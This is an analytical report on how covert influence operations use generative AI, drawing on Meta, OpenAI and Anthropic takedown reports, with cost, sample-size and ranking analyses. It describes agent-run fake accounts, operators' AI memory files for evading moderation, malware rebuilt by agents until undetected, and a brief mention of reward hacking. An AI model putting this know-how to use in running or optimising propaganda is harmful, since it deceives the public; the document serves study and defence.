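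*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) combines survey answers from about 1,500 Americans at different points in 2016 with a record of which of the agency's posts could have appeared in each person's Twitter feed. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and exposure was concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans. The researchers found no detectable link between exposure and changes in people's opinions or in whether and how they voted.

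This result can't rule out a small effect. If an ad's effect on votes is about a hundredth of its effect in a survey, as Hewitt and colleagues estimate, a study of 1,500 people could not detect it. Many of the most exposed users also already supported the candidate the agency favoured, which left little room for the posts to change their views. The study covers only Twitter, although the agency also used Facebook and Instagram. The result is still evidence against the idea that years of tracking engagement had given the agency unusually persuasive posts.

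Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda website with ties to Russia that adopted a language model. The site then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the articles from after the change about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study doesn't show that the site used readers' reactions to improve its articles.

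### Advertisements that hardly anyone sees

By 2026 covert influence operations routinely used generative AI. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, covers networks the company removed for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for accounts that work together and mislead people with false identities. Meta found some use of generative AI in every such network it described. Some networks used a model only for profile photos, while others had automated much of their content production, so the finding doesn't mean that models wrote most of the messages.

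Doppelganger, which Meta calls Russia's most persistent covert campaign, shows that an operation can produce many variants and still learn little about readers. Since late 2024 it has tried to run large numbers of ads on Facebook, each a picture with a few words on it. Meta calls them "memes to nowhere" because they don't link to any website, and the operation doesn't try to build an audience. Meta's software usually blocks the ads before anyone sees them, so the operators get few reactions to learn from. An ad that gets through may teach them something about Meta's filters, but not much about what persuades French or German voters.

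The operation's ads stopped suddenly in late January 2026 and came back in March, aimed at Hungary before its election. In late May they returned to France and Germany but no longer targeted Israel. The organisations behind Doppelganger also set up several smaller campaigns with different methods. One posed as local news outlets for readers in the European Union and Ukraine, and its Pages had about 1,300 followers. Another promoted a party in Armenia's June election, partly through invented members of the Armenian diaspora such as "Ani, 25", who was probably AI-generated.

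Meta attributes the split to years of pressure from its own enforcement, which would make it a deliberate redesign in response to that pressure. Elections in Hungary and Armenia could also explain it, because they may have led the operators' clients to ask for new campaigns. Neither explanation requires the operators to have compared how well different messages performed.

A network that Meta traced to France and Spain, and probably to Russian clients, adapted more clearly to the rules. It avoided Meta's restrictions on political ads by paying to promote patriotic posts with no political content. Once people had followed its Pages, it put political posts in their feeds. About 184,200 accounts followed the Pages, far more than followed the Doppelganger offshoots. However, Meta doesn't report that the operators tested which political posts worked best.

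### Surveys as feedback and as propaganda

The network that came closest to measuring beliefs combined its messages with opinion surveys. ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by the Moscow city government, ran the network with a Russian public relations firm. The network targeted Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and several African countries. In Moldova, it presented its surveys as the work of an invented research institute.

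Many of the questions were emotionally charged and leading. The network then ran ads that presented the answers as trustworthy statistics, so the surveys also supplied new messages. In the United States, it also used surveys in a way that looks more like measurement. It asked Americans whether they viewed the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev positively, while placing flattering articles about him on websites that publish for payment and promoting genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him.

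The operators could learn from a survey like this whether Dmitriev was popular, but not whether the articles had made him so. That would require a control group, and Meta does not report one. Somebody presumably read the results, since surveys cost money, but Meta does not report that they changed what the network published, and whether they did is unknown.

### Counterfeit reactions

Some operations fake engagement instead of learning from it. Meta removed a network based in Israel that it believes sold influence to several clients. The network's main accounts posed as news sources, religious organisations and political activists in countries including France, Togo and Angola. Clusters of automated fake accounts commented on the main accounts' posts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". The operators' software used an AI platform to write comments to suit each post.

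The aim was to win the main accounts more reach from engagement ranking. A ranker that treats replies as a sign of interest can count automated comments as real ones. The comments may also attract real people, since Donati and Song found that more Facebook users opened an ad when it had comments beneath it. Meta doesn't estimate how much extra reach the network gained. About 248,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts and 32,500 followed its Pages, but these counts may include fake accounts, of which the network itself had more than 1,200.

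Each comment responded to a particular post, so the model adapted its text to the context. An evolutionary search also needs a record of which earlier comments did well, and Meta does not describe one.

A commercial platform aimed at Malaysia did track engagement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence cases in which people used the company's Claude models. Anthropic links the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform's operator used Claude to build dashboards for about a thousand fake accounts on X. The dashboards showed how many likes and views the accounts generated for each person they promoted. The platform also divided voters by constituency, using census and electoral data.

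One dashboard setting let the user choose how many artificial views each person should receive. In one request, the operator asked for a million views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The figures for another senior official ran into the millions, although Anthropic could not verify them. A dashboard like this mainly shows whether the supplier has delivered what the client ordered, and contains little information about which messages real voters liked.

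Fake reactions can even make it harder to learn which messages people prefer. Suppose two posts about the incinerator receive 30 and 60 likes from residents, and fake accounts add 1,000 likes to each. The totals are 1,030 and 1,060, so a two-to-one lead looks like a difference of about 3 percent. The operator could subtract the fake likes, but a client who sees only the totals could not. If the platform's ranking software learns from the fake likes, it will also rank the two posts less accurately.

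### Writing to a schedule

Most of the other operations Anthropic describes used Claude to produce text in bulk. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, had it write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. The operation sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The operators chose each variant to suit an audience or a customer, and Anthropic doesn't report that they compared the results. On one occasion the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other, which left no time for how readers responded to one to influence the next.

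In Bangladesh, one person used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request false stories that favoured the Awami League, a party that had lost power. Each batch contained 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 image descriptions. The operator wanted them "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube at least a month ahead, so the operator could at best learn from reactions a month late. The instructions were based on a theory about what works, much like the theories that failed to predict which campaign ads would persuade.

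An operator in Kenya asked for batches of exactly 50 posts made to look like spontaneous comments, including some praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator chose the political message in advance and used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that these posts reached real people.

An operation in the Central African Republic selected staff by political and editorial criteria. A Russian-speaking organiser supplied stories to a radio station that the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary organisation, had set up. The organiser used Claude to write scoring rules for employees' articles, score the articles, and recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. The scores reflected how well the articles met the organiser's criteria and did not measure whether they convinced listeners.

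An Iranian opposition network, which Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, comes closer to using feedback from its audience. The network used Claude to learn a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 Telegram posts, and then to impersonate the activist in live conversations with the activist's contacts. The operators used about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people.

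In a conversation, each reply influences the next message. The profiles could also have helped the operators choose better arguments for each person, which would be learning from feedback. Anthropic documents the conversations and the profiles, but not whether the arguments became more convincing. The network's AI system also had shared memory files, which the operators updated over time. The files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The updates Anthropic describes would help the network keep to its message and evade moderation, but they do not include records of which messages persuaded people.

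### What operators report to their superiors

OpenAI has found a more explicit plan to test messages. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group posed as Americans and produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI believes the people behind this group worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients.

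These operators also asked ChatGPT to write and edit their work reports. One report about Facebook proposed combining ordinary posts with paid ads, supported by "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". This closely resembles the campaign loop, and the operators had a model available to write the variants. But it was a plan in a report to an employer, and OpenAI gives no test results or example of a message that changed because of a test.

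The operators would also have had very little engagement data to learn from, because most of the posts OpenAI found in its June investigation received little or no observable engagement. Suppose two versions of a post each get 100 views, and 1 percent of readers would like one version and 2 percent the other. The better version would get more likes only about 61 percent of the time. The two would tie about 21 percent of the time, and the worse version would win the rest. An operation without an audience can therefore generate any number of variants without finding out which is best.

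CyberScoop notes that OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it wants to build data centres in the United States, but that the company didn't claim foreign propaganda was driving opposition to the centres. OpenAI measures reach with the six-category Breakout Scale. Content in Category 1 stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2 for the two Chinese campaigns.

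In October OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about a Russian operation it named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to unidentified superiors. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did use ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents and audio scripts, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

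In reports to their superiors, the operators presented press coverage and reactions from public figures as successes. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

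OpenAI rated this operation Category Five, the first it had rated at that level. The operators had an incentive to make their work look effective, and OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had not caused. If superiors reward impressive reports, they may encourage more impressive reports instead of more effective propaganda. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the superiors believed the claims or ordered more of what seemed to work.

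Performance reports have appeared in other operations too. In an earlier operation that OpenAI called "Sneer Review", the operators had ChatGPT write a performance review of how they had set it up and run it. The operation's two Facebook Pages had no followers.

Russian operators who promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel, used ChatGPT for messages and monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that one operator repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of activity on a dozen related Telegram channels. Such summaries could guide the next posts or just fill a report. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but typical social media posts about the institute got few views. The institute also advertised on Facebook and Instagram, where, by Meta's figures, it spent about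 $6,400 and had at most 400 followers, or at least $16 per follower.

The Iranian operators got clearer feedback on their writing. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 articles. An editor's decision to accept or reject an article is a form of selection, and the operators could have learned from it which subjects and styles to offer next. Neither NPR nor Antoniuk reports that they did. Antoniuk says the operators' social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies.

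Darren Linvill, who worked on the study of the Russian-linked website, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranian operators, because it made their language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. That is evidence that a model can help a message get past an editor, but it doesn't show how readers reacted. One of the outlets has two million Facebook followers, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read the articles.

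OpenAI and Anthropic independently found that operations reached more people when they used outlets with existing audiences. OpenAI found that planted articles did better than fake social media accounts, and Anthropic found that radio and television stations had the widest reach. These findings fit the evidence from Twitter that who posts a message explains more of its spread than its content does. They also give operators a reason to work on getting access to an audience before they work on testing wordings.

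### Accounts run by agents

In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on operations that had automated much more of the work. According to a summary in *The Jerusalem Post*, state-backed groups in China and Iran and two private firms in Israel used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without constant instructions. The agents opened or ran fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. The agents were built on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. American officials told the *Times* that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an online campaign.

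A month earlier, Meta had written that it had not yet seen threat actors use agents "extensively at scale". The two accounts differ less than they seem to, partly because Meta's report mainly covers the first half of 2026 and what the company could see on its own services, whereas the newspaper's investigation includes X and TikTok. Meta's wording also doesn't rule out smaller uses, and Meta had itself found several networks experimenting with automated writing and posting. Thousands of agent-run accounts are a large number for one campaign, but far fewer than the roughly 575,000 mass-produced accounts from Pakistan that Meta describes in the same report's section on fraud.

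One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, disputes the newspaper's account of its work. The investigation found that the company ran about 1,000 fake accounts to manipulate discussion of the coming Israeli elections, posting both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and had been doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

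Sellek says the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. According to Sellek, the agents commented on posts to increase engagement, with little success. Both sides agree that agents ran the accounts but disagree about the purpose. Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with either a technical test or an attempt to stir up argument, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

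Agents could in principle check how their posts performed and adjust the next ones. The published details cover opening accounts, coordinating messages and writing comments, but do not establish that an agent compared several framings and kept the one that drew the best response.

### Generation is documented, learning mostly inferred

The table sets out the evidence for the operations with the most informative records.

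| Operation | Who wrote the messages | Feedback collected | Evidence that it changed messages | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | Staff | Likes, comments, reposts, audience size | Alleged feedback to writers | No detectable change in opinions or voting |
| Russian-linked website | People, later a language model | None documented | None | About as persuasive after adopting AI |
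| Doppelganger's ads | Operators, with some AI | None documented | None; changes of target and method have other explanations | Ads usually blocked before anyone saw them |
| ANO Dialog's survey network | Operators, with some AI | Opinion surveys | None documented | None published |
| "Mother-Child" network | AI wrote the comments | None documented | None beyond fitting comments to posts | Follower counts only |
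| Malaysian platform | Claude rewrote news stories | Likes and views, many of them artificial | None documented | Category Two |
| Iranian opposition network | Claude, under human editors | Private conversations | Profiles built; better arguments only inferred | Category Two |
| Data centre campaign | ChatGPT | Testing planned | None documented | Little or no engagement |
| "Dark Clark" | Mostly people | Press coverage and political reactions | None documented | Category Five |
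| "Bogus Bylines" | Operators, with ChatGPT | Editors' decisions | None documented | Almost 100 articles published |

The gaps in the fourth column may partly reflect limits on what each company can see. An AI company sees the prompts, but Anthropic says it can't follow an operation once the content is live. A platform sees the posts and the reactions, but not the prompts behind the posts. An investigator would usually need both the prompts and the reactions to show that reactions changed the next message. Operators can hide their prompts from AI companies by running a downloaded model on private computers, and OpenAI has reported that China's strategy for covert influence operations emphasises locally run Chinese models.

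The published cases are not a random sample either, because Anthropic chose its cases for being notable or new, and companies can describe only the operations they catch. An operation that learned quickly might be harder to catch. Still, if operators had routinely pasted engagement figures into Claude or ChatGPT and asked for improved versions of their messages, the companies would have been well placed to notice. The dashboards and work reports the companies found show that some operators do record results.

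Anthropic documented a complete loop in a neighbouring field, cyber espionage. A Russian-speaking group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to modify and rebuild it until none did. Each check gave the agents a clear result they could act on at once, whereas a change of mind is much harder to observe. Evading a moderation filter is more like evading security software than like persuading people, so propagandists may use the loop for evasion before they use it for persuasion.

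### What remains unknown about impact

Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

The usual measures don't show whether an operation persuaded anyone. The Breakout Scale measures attention and spread, so even a Category Five operation may not have changed anyone's mind. CyberScoop calls engagement from outsiders an imperfect but important sign of impact. Engagement is more useful for ruling out large effects than for establishing them, because a post that nobody saw can't have persuaded anybody.

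The likely effect also depends on reach. One of the larger Telegram channels that promoted the Burke Institute has 20,000 followers. If they all saw a message as persuasive as the average 2020 presidential ad (0.85 points in a survey), and it kept a hundredth of that effect outside the survey, it would win over about two of them. Effects might accumulate over many messages, but people who chose to follow the channel may already agree with it.

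Counting changed opinions would miss some of what operators achieve. In the Peruvian case, a forged request was reportedly enough to make a school hold an event, which gave journalists and a politician something real to react to. The operators influenced behaviour by convincing a few people at the school with one message, without needing to persuade the public.

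## How far could automation raise the scale and speed?

Hardly any published cases show influence operations changing their messages in response to their audiences, so the boldest claims about automation are about what operators could do in the future. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) suggested that propagandists might train language models on "click-through data or other proxies for influence". *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) said that groups of AI agents "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning variants far faster than people could.

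Goldstein and colleagues suggested that advertising firms had a financial reason to train models on clicks and might accidentally give propagandists the know-how. They called their projections plausible futures, not explicit forecasts. Meta has since trained AdLlama on clicks and published the method, but no public case shows a propagandist training a model this way. Musser (2023) calculated in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that even states running many large operations a year were unlikely to save money by training custom models. But adapting an existing model costs much less than building one.

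### What a swarm would be

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. A thousand fake accounts that post a model's texts on a fixed schedule would not qualify, because their posts don't depend on how readers react.

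The article separates documented trends from projections. The documented trends include deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the Russian-linked website that, after adopting a language model, published more without becoming less credible. The millions of tests are a projection, and they depend on the agents getting "sufficient signals". Schroeder and colleagues also call the ways swarms might harm democracy "conditional claims".

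Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They describe a ladder of four levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Assisted writing | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators |
| Coordinated personas | Gives many accounts separate identities, largely under human direction |
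| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate goals |

They call the top level speculative. Millions of A/B tests would require at least an adaptive campaign, and most operations that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have described fit the two levels below it. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms, because people can supply local knowledge and accounts that others already trust.

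### Writing is cheap, but reading the drafts is not

AI companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Suppose each post takes 500 tokens of instructions and 60 tokens of output. A million posts would then cost about $110 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, at the off-peak prices in Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). The same posts would cost $6,400 with one of the strongest public models, at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Any reasoning a model writes out before answering would add to these costs.

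Operators who don't want a company to see their prompts can run a smaller model on their own computers. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested four small models, including one built into the Chrome browser. Each model played eight political personas, such as a sarcastic far-right one, and replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models wrote 11,520 replies and never refused. One of the same models, in a separate run, scored how well each reply fitted its persona, and the average scores were above 4 out of 5.

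The extreme personas' replies became more extreme when the models answered a counter-argument instead of the original post. The scoring model flagged 69 to 85 percent of these replies, depending on which model wrote them, up from 42 to 64 percent. An operator who lets agents argue with strangers may therefore get a different message from the one in the instructions.

Olejnik concludes that small models can now run influence operations from end to end and that only connecting the parts remains. The experiment supports this only for writing and scoring text. It involved no accounts or readers, didn't measure persuasion, and relied on a model's scores without checking them against human judgments. The models also mostly missed the target length of about 300 characters, so a text with a high persona score isn't necessarily ready to post.

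If people check the drafts, their wages soon exceed the cost of the model. Goldstein and colleagues give a simple condition for when a model saves money, provided that running it costs next to nothing:

drafts reviewed per hour ÷ posts written by hand per hour > 1 ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Suppose staff earn $15 an hour and write ten posts in that time, so each post costs $1.50. If they can instead review 50 drafts an hour and half are usable, each usable post costs $0.60, so the model is worth using. Musser estimated that a model starts to save money when about a quarter of its outputs are usable, and that a very reliable model can cut costs by up to 70 percent. But a million reviewed posts would still cost $600,000 in wages, and review limits how fast the operator can post. To get the full benefit of the model's speed, the operator has to post texts that nobody has read.

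Automation is riskier for operators in some languages than in others. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite evaluations in which models performed much worse in African languages than in English. A model can write a grammatical sentence and still get the politics or the slang wrong. The shortage of data that limits these models also weakens automated moderation in those languages, so operators may make more mistakes but also get caught less often.

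### Accounts are cheap, but readers are not

Many platforms ask new users to enter a code sent to a phone number. Vendors with banks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports their prices for the year to July 2025. The global average was about $0.10 for an account on X or Instagram, $0.11 on TikTok and $1.02 on WhatsApp. By country, a verification cost $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID.

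At ten cents each, verifying 10,000 accounts on X would cost $1,000, though many of the accounts may not work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large vendor and over 90 percent with another. IntelEye put its success rate at about 10 percent. Even if each working account cost ten times as much, the price would rarely stop a well-funded operation from getting accounts.

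A new account has no audience. Suppose an operator has 1,000 working accounts that each post ten times a day, and each post reaches 100 people. The operator gets a million showings a day, whether the accounts publish 10,000 different posts or repeat a single one. A model can increase the number of variants, but then each variant gets fewer showings. Posting more often may not help much either, because people have limited attention and the operator's posts compete with one another.

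Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency to illustrate how cost and slow iteration held back human staff. But a small group of Twitter users accounted for most of the exposure to the agency's posts, and faster writing alone would not have changed that. In some countries, many people don't use the internet, so posts can't reach them directly, although journalists and radio hosts can pass on what they see online. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that 36 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025.

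An operator can also buy reach. Ten euros would pay for about 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post, according to a 2022 study that the University of Cambridge cites. Fake views and comments give the operator no feedback from real readers. Ads reach real people directly but cost far more than the text. At an assumed $5 per thousand showings, a test that needs 326,000 showings would cost $1,630.

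### How many people does a test need?

To find out which of two posts has the higher click-through rate, a tester needs roughly this many showings:

showings per variant = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true click-through rates. The 1.96 holds the risk of finding a nonexistent difference to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting a real one. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference requires a sample about four times as large.

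| True click-through rates | Showings per variant | Showings for a million two-variant tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% and 1.1% | 163,000 | 326 billion |
| 1.0% and 1.2% | 43,000 | 85 billion |
| 1.0% and 1.5% | 7,700 | 15 billion |
| 1.0% and 2.0% | 2,300 | 4.6 billion |

The Upworthy headline tests that Robertson and colleagues analysed had about 370 million showings in total. A million tests of the most demanding kind in the table would need nearly 900 times as many. An operator with a million showings a day could finish about three of these tests a day, so a million would take some 890 years. Tests designed to detect a doubling of the click-through rate need far fewer showings, and the same operator could run over 200 of them a day, but few rewordings double a post's clicks. Schroeder and colleagues also write that agents could run thousands of experiments per hour. Even a thousand an hour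 would use 4.6 million showings an hour if every experiment were designed to detect a doubling.

Running more tests also produces more false results. If a million tests each compare two equally good posts, about 50,000 will appear to show a winner.

These figures overstate the problem for an evolutionary search, which only has to choose better than chance many times and doesn't have to be sure about any one variant. Suppose true click-through rates vary around 1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. An operator who splits 326,000 showings between two posts and keeps the leader can expect a gain of about 0.05 points. Spreading the same showings over twenty posts makes each result much less reliable, but the expected gain rises to about 0.15 points because having more posts to choose from adds more to the gain than the extra noise subtracts. With a hundred posts, the expected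 gain falls to about 0.12 points. Automated writing therefore helps up to a few dozen variants, after which the operator needs more readers.

Measuring belief is harder. Suppose 50 percent of people who see one variant support a candidate, compared with 51 percent of those who see the other. A test with the same error rates would need about 39,000 survey respondents per variant. To know whether either variant persuades at all, the campaign also needs a control group, which brings the total to about 118,000 people. At $2.50 per respondent, the price in Hewitt and colleagues' simulation, one comparison would cost nearly $300,000. Surveying people both before and after they see the message could cut the number needed to about a fifth, if their two answers correlate at 0.9. But the effect of a 2020 presidential ad typically differed from the average by only about a third of a percentage point,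 so most real comparisons would need far more people.

### Ways round the shortage of readers

An operator can learn about features that many posts share instead of testing each post separately. Eight features that a post about the incinerator may or may not have, such as a photograph, a threat or a joke, can be combined in 256 ways. If the operator shows each combination about 1,270 times, the total is again about 326,000 showings. Each feature appears in half of them, so the operator can compare about 163,000 showings with a photograph to about 163,000 without one, and use the same data for the other seven features.

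Adding up successful features works well if each feature has the same effect in every post. But a threat and a joke may each attract clicks and still look absurd together. An operator who relies on this method will choose the post that contains all the successful features, where the assumption is most likely to fail.

Reward models pool results more flexibly, and they let an operator with no audience learn from the results of other people's posts. Singh and colleagues trained models on companies' public tweets, and a propagandist could do the same with posts by politicians or activists. This is probably the best way to get around the limit on feedback. But the scores would still only predict likes, and training against them for too long could lead to reward hacking, as it did with AdLlama.

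Simulated audiences let the search run without human readers. Having 100 simulated readers react to each of 1,000 posts costs about $12 at DeepSeek's off-peak prices, assuming 600 input tokens and 50 output tokens per reaction. Adding more simulated readers reduces the random noise in the scores, but not the errors that all of them share. Retesting the winning post on the same simulated audience will therefore mostly repeat the first test's errors.

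*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates entire campaigns, with up to 100,000 agents on an artificial social network. A post has no effect until it appears in a simulated user's feed and the software records that the user encountered it. A language model then judges the encounter, and a fixed rule turns the judgment into a change in the user's beliefs. The researchers compare each campaign to a matching run that has no operators.

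This lets Olejnik and colleagues trace a result back to the posts that caused it, which is almost impossible on a real platform. But they treat the model's judgments as measurements, not as the truth, and write that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion. If an operator used a system like this to optimise messages, the system would select those that suited its judge and update rule.

### What each round passes on to the next

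Finding a good post is only part of an evolutionary search, because the next round has to build on it. Animal breeders predict progress from one generation to the next with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average is above their generation's average. Heritability is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit on average, and the response is the resulting rise in the average. If a farmer's cows average 20 litres of milk a day and the farmer breeds only from those that average 25, the selection differential is 5 litres. With a heritability of 0.3, the response is 1.5 litres, so the next generation will average 21.5 litres.

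Some of the winning messages' measured lead over the average is luck, and rewriting loses some of the rest. Suppose posts have an average click-through rate of 1 percent and the winners measured 1.3 percent. If half of that lead was luck and the rewrites keep half of what was real, heritability is 0.25 and the next round will average 1.075 percent. Ten rounds with the same selection differential of 0.3 percentage points would raise the average to 1.75 percent. If the rewrites keep none of the real lead, the average stays at 1 percent however many rounds the operator runs.

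A language model may keep the wrong parts of a successful post, because clicks don't show why people clicked. The school post about the incinerator may have won because it mentioned a distance of 400 metres, because it said "your child", or because it happened to reach more parents. A model that keeps the angry tone but drops the school could lose the whole advantage. A reward model can help if it has learned which of these details matter.

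Near-copies of a winning message keep most of its lead, but they differ little from one another, which leaves less variation to select from in the next round. An operator therefore has to balance keeping what worked against trying something new. Readers can also tire of a style between rounds, as may have happened with Upworthy's headlines, and then even a close copy will do worse than the original.

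A researcher could measure heritability directly by testing a set of posts on one group of people, having a model rewrite all of them, including the failures, and testing the rewrites on another group. The slope of a line relating the rewrites' results to those of the original posts would estimate heritability. Using beliefs as the outcome would be expensive, for the reasons above.

### Where the time goes

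Automation speeds up writing the most, while measuring what readers do and believe remains slow, so the gain depends on how much of each round is spent writing. Suppose a copywriter needs eight hours to write twenty posts, and the operator with a million showings a day needs another eight to collect 326,000 showings. A model that writes the posts instantly cuts the round from sixteen hours to eight, so the operator learns twice as fast. If the operator has to wait three days for survey answers instead, the round falls from 80 hours to 72, and the operator learns only 11 percent faster. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which implies that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part used to take.

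If one of the largest platforms has a billion daily users who each see 100 posts, it shows posts 100 billion times a day. At that volume, it could run a million tests comparing a 1.0 percent rate with a 1.1 percent rate in just over three days. An advertiser or a political party can use some of this capacity by letting the platform's software choose among its ads, but the software will choose by the platform's measure of success. A covert operation gets much less feedback unless it buys ads or takes over accounts with large audiences. It can learn more from each person in private conversation, because a reply reveals more than a click, but it has to find people willing to talk.

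## What can weaken the selection of manipulative messages?

To run the automated loop, an operator needs variants to post, accounts that people see, a ranking that favours some variants over others, and a record of how people responded. Platforms, AI companies and governments can interfere with each of these. Researchers have most often tested changes to the ranking, which alter each variant's fitness.

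Demoting one framing doesn't necessarily help the calmest one. In the incinerator example, if the platform detected threats and cut the school post's fitness from 1.5 to 1.0, the joke about the chimney would have about 60 percent of the showings by the fifth round, and the post about bills would have about 2 percent. For a different kind of post to win, the platform has to change what it rewards.

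### Asking people what they want to see

A platform could rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed and found it less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. A feed like this could leave people hearing mainly from those they agree with. The researchers also tried a version that, when a person wanted two tweets equally, ranked the one less hostile towards the other party higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

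Few people answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button, so platforms rarely know what users want to see and would have to predict most preferences from a small number of answers. YouTube has long used survey answers to do this, according to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024). That study instead tested ranking by quality. It trained software to recognise constructive or curious comments and moved those comments up the page, and readers then perceived more respect in the discussion.

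### Approval across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known way to score this is the one X uses for Community Notes. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of the programme, set out the formula:

predicted rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

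General mood is how readily raters as a whole approve of notes, and friendliness is how much more or less readily a particular rater approves of them. The positions place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the software finds the division that best accounts for how people vote. It isn't given labels for who is liberal or conservative. X shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40.

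Suppose a platform applied the formula to posts about the incinerator, in a town where 80 percent of raters oppose it. Opponents have position +1 and supporters −1, the general mood is 0.30, and all raters are equally friendly. A post's helpfulness is then the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.30.

| Post | Approval among opponents | Approval among supporters | Overall approval | Helpfulness |
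|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They are building it 400 metres from your child's school." | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.20 |
| "The council should publish the emissions tests before we vote." | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.43 |

The school post is slightly more popular, but only the second post passes the threshold. Having more opponents in town doesn't help the school post, because the software attributes their approval to their viewpoint. The real software also penalises large values, and according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on positions. A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only when viewpoint explains its votes poorly.

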